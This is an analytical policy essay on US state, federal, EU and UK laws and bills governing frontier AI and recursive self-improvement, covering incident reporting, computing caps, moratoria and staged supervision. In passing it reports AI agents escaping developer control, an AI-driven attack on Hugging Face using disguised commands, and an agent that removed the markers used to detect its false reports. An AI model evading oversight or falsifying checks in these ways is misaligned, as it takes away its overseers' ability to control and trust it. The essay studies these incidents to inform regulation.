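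The count of operations includes those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 10²⁴ a month for continual learning, the model would reach the limit after ten months. An agent that rewrites its own notes and tools adds almost nothing to the count, even if it improves a lot.

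SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

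The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up slowly. If a drifting agent cost a million customers $2,000 each in separate incidents, the $2 billion total would not count.

The word "foreseeable" is awkward in a law about systems that their developers can't fully predict. On a narrow reading, a developer could leave a danger out of its assessments because nobody could have foreseen it, although assessments are meant to find such dangers. A judge would more likely ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, as the House of Lords did in a case about a boy burned in a paraffin lamp explosion. The statute names evading control as a kind of harm, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable in general.

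"Material" may cause more disputes, because the Act doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count. A company might call a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster immaterial. The company also applies the definition long before any judge does.

### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. SB 53 requires companies to have thresholds but lets them choose the levels.

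The company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Its framework describes how it decides whether a modification is large enough to need a new report. The EU AI Act, by contrast, defines substantial modification for high-risk systems.

Releasing a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that a developer uses only to build its successor needs no public report. SB 53 partly fills this gap. Frameworks must cover the risks of internal deployment (a developer's use of its own model inside the company), especially the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. The summaries are confidential, and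 a developer could use a new model for most of a quarter before telling the state about it.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Deception by a model is the only kind that requires no harm. It counts if the model tricks its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

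The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend mainly on the rule about deception. The disguised commands that METR found might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that they did not make a catastrophe more likely. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, thinks this was a mistake. According to California, OpenAI lost control of agents during testing at least 80 times, and SB 53 probably does not cover most of those incidents either.

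Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent using an improvised message board would rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking.

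A large frontier developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and about ten minutes of revenue for a company with $50 billion. The statute sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and publish basic information about new models.

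### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law began as a stricter bill. According to the government relations firm MultiState, one version would have barred developers from releasing a model if they found that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had agreed with legislators to amend it, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law.

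The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban releasing dangerous models. It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, does too. The three laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

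| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

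In New York and Illinois, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. If staff saw strong evidence of a reportable incident but decided not to look further, the New York and Illinois deadline could pass while the company still said it had discovered nothing. All three states define an incident the same way, so the shorter deadline doesn't make more incidents reportable.

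New York's RAISE Act requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act. The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The Act's section on rules mentions only extra reporting and publication duties, so a kill switch would probably need a new law. On November 17, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

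Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

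An audit of this kind checks whether a company has obeyed the law and followed its framework, but the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised one short test a year and ran it could therefore get a clean report, while one that completed 48 of the 50 demanding tests it promised would have to explain the missing two.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

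The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are strictest for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires the provider to reduce these risks even if its own documents don't promise to. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

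The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Providers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of other AI models among the possible causes. Under the Code, developers looking for systemic risks should also consider whether a model can automate AI research.

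The Code sets no level at which automated research becomes too dangerous. Each company defines its own risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and estimates when it will reach that tier. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. The AI Office sees the company's framework and a report on each model, so officials can at least challenge a judgement that looks too lenient.

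The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would fit that description better than it fits California's definition. But the Act generally applies to models placed on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was an unreleased prototype. The EU's duties may therefore not apply to a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, whereas SB 53 expressly covers internal deployment.

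### How a company's own threshold becomes a legal duty

A number chosen by a company can acquire legal force. One example is Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research, which is, in short, a doubling of the earlier pace of progress, with automation as a plausible cause. For simplicity, suppose that Anthropic's framework also requires an outside review of its safeguards before the company makes extensive internal use of a model past that threshold.

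Anthropic was legally free to set its threshold at a factor of 1.5 or 3 instead of a doubling. But once the threshold and the promised review are in its published framework, SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow them. If Anthropic crossed the threshold and skipped the review, it would break the law even if nobody was harmed.

The attorney general would first have to prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's published estimate falls just short of a doubling, but the range around it extends well past that, so each side could cite the same report. It is harder to prove in court that a whole company's research has reached a certain pace than to prove a score on a fixed test.

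The state would also need the company's records. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full versions for five years. The attorney general can demand documents during an investigation. In September, the state subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

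If the state won, Anthropic would owe at most $1 million for breaking its framework. It could owe another $1 million for falsely stating that it was complying, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. In Illinois, starting in 2028, an auditor might find the missing review before the attorney general did.

Anthropic could also change the threshold. Under all three state laws, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It needs nobody's permission, and no official has to accept the justification. Anthropic could raise the threshold from 2 to 3 in the week before it expected to reach 2, and the review would no longer be due. It would be much harder to excuse a review it had already missed, because the old framework was in force when the review was due.

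A company has other reasons to avoid rewriting its framework. Journalists, investors and its own staff would read the justification, and a change made just before a threshold would have applied would look suspicious. In Europe, the company would also have to explain the change to the AI Office, and it would still have a duty to reduce systemic risks. Some rewrites are reasonable, though. A company that could never replace a test would have to keep using it even after it had saturated and no longer detected progress.

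### The complaint against OpenAI's framework

A dispute over OpenAI shows how this can work in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of the four risks that the EU's Code requires companies to assess, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

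The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times this year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said it is "totally up to" companies to choose the rules in their frameworks, but they must then follow them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older document, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. The Midas Project replies that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

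OpenAI's position is difficult on the published facts, though it may have a good answer. If it never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of the assessments and their results. Its best argument may be that its existing safety reports contain equivalent information under other names, which would be easier to show for hacking than for loss of control.

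OpenAI's maximum fine would be $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted one for each missing tier (four risks for each of three releases). The Midas Project cannot sue for these fines, so the dispute will reach a court under SB 53 only if the attorney general sues.

### Whether the law should set a minimum standard

A company that makes precise promises exposes itself to fines that a vaguer rival avoids. Suppose one company promises in its framework to pause its automated research if progress doubles, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If progress doubles at both and neither pauses, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Lawyers at both companies will therefore prefer the vaguer wording when they next update their frameworks.

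*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, although Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten human existence. Bullock sees no realistic way to use the law to make xAI as open as its competitors, but he still thinks California was right to start with a light law.

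The case for flexible duties starts from what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. As in Collingridge's dilemma, lawmakers must choose between acting before they know the facts and acting too late. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and officials check their claims.

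Tests of automated research can saturate quickly, and a law that named one would then need amending. This is a strong argument against writing a particular test into a statute. A flexible law also lets companies try different methods, so legislators can later compare the results.

Uncertainty about how the technology will develop is a weaker argument against minimum requirements than against detailed ones, because some minimums don't depend on predicting that development. Legislators could require every large developer to assess a model before using it extensively for its own research, without specifying the test. They could also require companies to report every serious loss of control, even if nobody is hurt.

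The narrow definition of an incident also makes SB 53 less effective at collecting evidence, which it was designed to do. The law should capture near misses, because small failures are more common than disasters and show how disasters might happen. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If most losses of control are never reported to the office, that summary could make the risk look smaller than it is.

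By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It isn't required to review the definition of a critical safety incident. Ziosi expects California will also have to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build up its capacity to evaluate models and respond to possible recursive self-improvement (RSI).

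### A federal bill to track self-improvement

A month after the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill aimed directly at automated AI research. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides' office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the researchers' open letter on building tools to slow AI development.

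The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. When CAISI tests a model before release, it would have to measure this ability directly. It could also ask companies for internal figures on how much AI contributes to their research, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and how the companies made those estimates.

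Such figures would make the companies' claims about RSI easier to compare, because each company now measures something different. An official who knew the methods behind each estimate could work out whether a gap between two companies was real or came from how they counted.

The bill's main weakness is its limited reach. Whitesides's office describes the power to request figures as part of testing agreements between companies and the government, so a laboratory with no such agreement might not have to provide any. The bill is also limited to monitoring. If CAISI found that one company's research had suddenly become ten times faster, any response would require authority under another law.

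### Outside verifiers and the three-year block on state laws

The Great American AI Act would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it as a discussion draft and had not formally introduced it as of July 2026. Its duties to publish frameworks and report incidents closely follow SB 53, but it would also let the Department of Commerce set rules on the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of what companies publish, which could stop them from publishing bare-bones frameworks.

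The draft would make CAISI a separate agency with $100 million a year and have it license independent verification organisations. These companies would regularly assess whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, which is harder to judge than whether the developer had kept its promises. CAISI would write rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke a verifier's licence.

Licensing matters because developers choose and pay their auditors. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors in Illinois to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and thinks the state lacks the capacity to stop them. A licensed auditor could lose its licence for being lenient. If a lenient audit earned a firm $1 million but carried a 10% chance of losing a licence worth $20 million, the expected loss of $2 million would exceed the gain.

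However, Bullock points out that the draft might not require companies to act on a verifier's findings. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire a verifier or for refusing it access to records, but a company told that its safeguards were inadequate might be free to leave them unchanged.

In return for these federal duties, the draft would block states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, changing its weights and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. Laws that apply to everyone would survive, as would some rules on what happens after deployment, so negligence claims could presumably continue.

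Some commentators think the draft's preemption would affect only SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and similar laws. Bullock would consider losing those laws a reasonable exchange for stronger federal versions, but he doubts that a court would read the draft so narrowly, because no existing preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating". He calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its preemption, as written, makes it worse than nothing.

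The definition of development would, oddly, leave states with more power over ordinary continual learning than over RSI, where the possible harm is much larger. A state might still be able to regulate a customer service agent that keeps learning, because that learning takes place after deployment. It probably could not limit how a laboratory uses AI to train the next model, because that model is still in development.

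Bullock argues against leaving the matter to the states because only the federal government has the staff and legal powers for serious regulation, and he says it needs years to build up expertise. As an example of what happens without a federal law, he cites the government's use of export controls on June 12 to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model because of its hacking abilities. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Whether or not the danger justified the decision, officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no established procedure for contesting it.

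That argument supports creating a federal regulator, but it doesn't show that the states must stop regulating first. CAISI would need time to write its rules and license verifiers. If the three-year block began when the Act passed and that work took two years, state duties would be suspended for two years before outside verification began. Congress could avoid most of this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when an equivalent federal one was in force.

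## Proposed bans, pauses and computing caps on self-improvement

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they manage the risks of their models, but a developer that keeps its promises may automate its research at any speed. Several bills from 2026 would restrict the research itself, though none had become law by early December. The bills range from a cap on computing power to prison sentences for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

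### What California's SB 27 would limit

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would regulate computing power, which a laboratory needs to train models and to run the agents that help design them. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the figures.

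The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53, could limit the computing used for frontier research. It could also delay or restrict the internal deployment of models that automate AI research, and require a minimum share of computing for risk mitigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill could lead to speed limits on progress and even absolute limits on capability.

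Accounts of the bill differ on when the limits would start. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that companies would face a cap and a waiting period, which the office would adjust every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office could impose limits only after making regulatory findings and reviewing less burdensome options. The two accounts are consistent if the bill sets the first limits and the office needs findings only to change them. But if the office needs findings before any limit applies, laboratories could continue their current work while officials gathered evidence.

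Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name. He fears explosive growth in capabilities that people could not control, and said "we have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back", according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

A mandatory wait before using a new model internally would slow a laboratory most when its models had become most useful for research. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months and must wait two months before using it, so it spends half its time working with the previous model. The wait slows its research by about 8% if each model makes research 20% faster than the one before, and by 25% if each model doubles the speed. The delay improves safety directly only if someone uses those two months to test the model.

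### How a computing cap works, and how a laboratory could avoid it

Suppose the law lets a laboratory use at most 30% of its computing power for research. A laboratory with 100 units could use 30 for research, and if it doubled its total to 200, it could use 60. A percentage cap therefore lets research computing grow as fast as the laboratory can buy chips. To hold research at 30 units, officials would have to cut the cap to 15%, which they could do at a quarterly review.

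A percentage cap also favours laboratories with many customers. A company with 1,000 units of computing could use 300 on research, while one with 100 units and no customers would have to leave most of its chips idle. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about SB 27's fractional caps.

The laboratory could avoid the cap by relabelling research as customer service. Suppose it uses 45 units for research, 45 for customers and 10 for risk mitigation. The research includes a 15-unit training run for its next coding model. A large customer has asked for a better coding assistant, so the laboratory records the run as customer service and reports 30, 60 and 10. The label is partly true, because the customer will get the new model.

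Evaluators could stop this by counting any job that changes a model's weights as research, whoever asked for it. But the laboratory could have its current model answer millions of coding questions for customers and save the best answers as training data. Answering questions changes no weights, so these jobs would count as customer service even if they supplied much of the next model's training data. To count them properly, evaluators would have to trace how the laboratory used the answers.

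Computing caps would also have to count the computing used by AI agents that do research. Under the simple formula used earlier to estimate how much AI speeds up research, output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing for experiments. Halving the computing for experiments cuts output by 29%, but a laboratory could make up the loss by doubling its labour. It could do this easily if the labour comes from AI agents whose computing it records as ordinary office use. If agents do all the work and the cap includes the computing they run on, halving the total halves output.

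Better methods would weaken the cap even if every label were accurate. If researchers learn to do twice as much with each unit of computing every year, 30 units next year will accomplish as much as 60 do today. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the pace of research steady, which would require reliable measurements of how quickly methods were improving.

### AB 1 and the California moratorium bill

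AB 1 would let a laboratory automate its research unless an assessment or an official found the danger too great. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill as a way to strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. Mowshowitz notes that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lowers the law's computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's.

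AB 1's strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses revenue instead, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell can avoid most of that law's duties. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work inside such a laboratory, so the laboratory could not pick lenient ones.

The bill would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to include losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including to suspend a model's training, use or release.

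With these powers, the state might have stopped the tests before the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could have told the state about the warning signs in May and June, but the evaluator would have had to take those signs more seriously than OpenAI's own staff did.

A separate California bill, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would temporarily pause the development of RSI technology, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also describes a "temporary moratorium on self-improving artificial intelligence". This is almost certainly SB 11, which Mowshowitz lists as an outright moratorium. Legislators could end McNerney's pause gradually by replacing it with a cap like Becker's and then raising the cap.

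The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Any bill that passes will go to Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, who supports new rules on AI. Timing may be a bigger problem than a veto. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups sponsoring SB 27 and AB 1, wrote that full RSI could begin in 2027, although he called this very uncertain. A California bill signed in autumn 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators can make a law take effect immediately, but this requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

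SB 27 and AB 1 both provide for penalties, and whether these deter laboratories will depend partly on their size. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for the richest laboratories, which might pay it and exceed a cap. An order to suspend training would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

### Federal and British bills

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act in September 2026. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or independently change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it.

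Under this design, the ban continues until the agency writes its rules, so developers would have a strong reason to help it finish. If SB 27's limits depend on official findings, developers would instead benefit from delay. The drawback of Khanna's approach is that a president who disliked the agency could leave it without staff, and the temporary ban would become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

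Khanna's bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and on anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. These penalties would deter a reckless manager, but they would be harder to apply when a system disables a safeguard itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an agent removed the markers that researchers used to detect false reports. No employee had disabled anything, so in a similar case a prosecutor would have to show that someone knowingly deployed a system the agency had not approved.

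On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders went further, proposing a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Unlike a temporary ban, a permanent one would stay in force until Congress passed another law, even if researchers found a reliable way to control such systems.

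The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and has sponsors from both parties. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order developers to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The bill would not stop a laboratory from automating its research, and it would help only if somebody recognised the danger while the model was still on computers the developer controlled.

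In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the nonprofit ControlAI drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences, with penalties that could include large fines or imprisonment. It covers systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Precursors to such systems would also be monitored and restricted.

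The British definition depends on what a system can do, however it gained that ability. A model with frozen weights could therefore meet it, while an agent that rewrites its own code might not. Officials could not safely test directly whether a model can overpower the authorities, so they would have to rely mainly on the rules on precursors. Those rules would affect today's laboratories much sooner if automated AI research counted as a precursor.

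| Bill | What it would restrict | Who decides | How long the limit lasts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27 (California) | Computing for AI research and early internal use of new models | Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly review | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| AB 1 (California) | Use of unassessed models, and any model under an emergency order | Office of Emergency Services, informed by state-assigned evaluators | Assessment needed for each model | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
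| SB 11 (California) | Development of RSI | The legislature | Temporary | Introduced December 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | RSI, and models that change their own goals or controls | A new federal agency | Until safeguards exist and the agency approves | Announced September 2026 |
| Sanders bill (US) | Superintelligence | Congress, with a new department to police the industry | Permanent | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |
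| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Models without a shutdown control, and any model under a shutdown order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Depends on the order | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Superintelligence and its precursors | Criminal courts | Indefinite | Introduced, with little chance of passing |

Private member's bills like Sobel's rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Pinsent Masons thought Sanders's bill was also unlikely to progress, because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. Federal bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

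### Three cases that test the definitions

Ginns and colleagues' definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) excludes cases where a model changes the code that trains its successor and an engineer approves the change. If Khanna's bill adopted that definition, a company could avoid the ban by having engineers approve changes they had barely read. If the bill instead covered any AI contribution to a successor, it would stop much of the work that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now do. A cap on all research computing avoids the choice between these definitions, because a run uses the same amount of computing whether or not anyone approved the code.

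Suppose a model labels which of a million web pages are worth using to train its successor. A much weaker program could do this, and people still design the successor. But a model might also label the successor's answers as good or bad during reinforcement learning. Those labels determine which behaviour training rewards, so mistakes in them could affect everything the successor does. A law that treated all data labelling alike would be too strict on labelling pages or too lenient on grading answers.

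Newsweek describes SB 27's cap as applying to frontier research and development generally, whereas Focal News describes it as applying to recursive self-improvement (RSI). If the cap covers all frontier research and development, both labelling jobs would count toward it. If it covers only RSI, the company could argue that labelling data is ordinary preparation, and the evaluators would have to decide how much of a successor an AI system must build before the work counts as RSI.

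Ginns and colleagues' wording may also be too broad. If the coding agent decides on a note for its next job, writes it, checks that it helps and then uses it, the agent has literally proposed, implemented, evaluated and integrated a change to itself without human involvement. A bill that copied this wording might therefore forbid a note about which command runs the tests, while allowing a laboratory to automate almost everything except the final approval.

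Khanna's second prohibition handles this case better because it concerns what the change affects. A note about a command alters no objective or safeguard, but a note on how to reach the internet from a closed test environment arguably alters the agent's containment, so the ban could apply to it. SB 27 would probably not affect either note, since the computing an agent uses while working for a customer counts as customer service. That seems right for an office assistant, but the same gap could cover a research agent that a laboratory both sold access to and used internally.

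### Objections and replies

These cases show why critics could call a ban on self-improvement too vague. People need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, and an engineer could reasonably wonder whether approving a model's code was a crime. U.S. courts accept vaguer wording in economic regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law, so the objection is stronger against Khanna's bill than against SB 27. Requiring proof that someone acted knowingly also weakens the objection. Legislators could reduce the doubt further by listing specific acts, such as letting a model change its own safety tests without approval, and leaving the rest to a regulator that can update its rules.

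Cost is a separate objection, but it is easy to exaggerate because chips that a laboratory may not use for research can still serve customers. If each unit earns $12 million a year in research and $10 million serving customers, moving 15 units out of research costs the company $30 million a year, not the full $180 million they would have earned there. The public would lose more if the research would have led to new medicines, whose value to the public does not appear in the company's accounts. Becker also says that the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided.

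A limit that applies to all five leading laboratories can put each at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone, because none would fall behind the others. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, said at a press conference that companies skip basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". Mowshowitz expects complaints that the bills would protect big companies from competition, but points out that the meaningful restrictions apply only to the frontier laboratories, which weakens that objection.

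A ban could also stop research that makes AI safer. Anthropic's agents, for example, were helping to build more controllable successors when they worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A law against AI that improves its successors might forbid this along with research on raw ability. SB 27 partly addresses this objection by letting officials require laboratories to devote a minimum share of their computing to risk mitigation.

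That share also gives laboratories a reason to relabel their work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful to customers, so a laboratory could honestly describe much of its ordinary work as risk mitigation. Officials could count only work whose results the laboratory discloses to other developers. A company would then have less reason to disguise a valuable improvement as safety research, because its rivals would get it too. The results of some safety work, such as studying how a model might hide its plans, would have to be disclosed confidentially.

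The last objection concerns who should hold these powers. Congress may override state laws, and California may struggle to control research that a company runs in a Texas data centre. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. That law governed what people could sell in California, whereas SB 27 would also limit work that may never lead to a sale there. California's case is stronger when a laboratory has its headquarters and staff in the state. Irene Liu of Stanford Law School told Focal News that California feels the need to act because so many of the companies are there and the federal government is doing nothing.

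An emergency office might also misuse a power to halt a company's research, or lack the expertise to use it well. California's office is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, though AB 1 provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could supply some of that expertise. Requiring the office to make findings and review milder options would give a company something specific to challenge in court. Anthropic had no such procedure when federal officials restricted its Fable 5 model in June.

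Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects it in ten years could agree with him on everything else and still prefer to start with AB 1, which gathers evidence and allows a halt without limiting research from the outset.

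### Supervising self-improvement in stages

A regulator could also allow automated research to continue but require more supervision as its steps become harder to reverse. Newsweek reports that a Microsoft white paper calls for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, including recursive self-improvement. Ginns and colleagues have proposed a detailed version, partly because they think a moratorium would work only if every leading developer joined, and they don't expect such an agreement.

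In their design, the research model works in a closed environment and can act on the outside world only through a gateway, which is ordinary software, not an AI model. The gateway allows only operations that people have approved in advance, records everything the model does and can stop any action. A copy of the record stays outside the company, so the model cannot erase the evidence of a mistake.

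Before each project, researchers would sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Running a small experiment might be routine and go ahead without delay. Changing the next model's training, or the tests people will use to judge it, would require a written case and a person's approval. Creating or promoting a successor would always need human approval, even if the rest of the project was routine.

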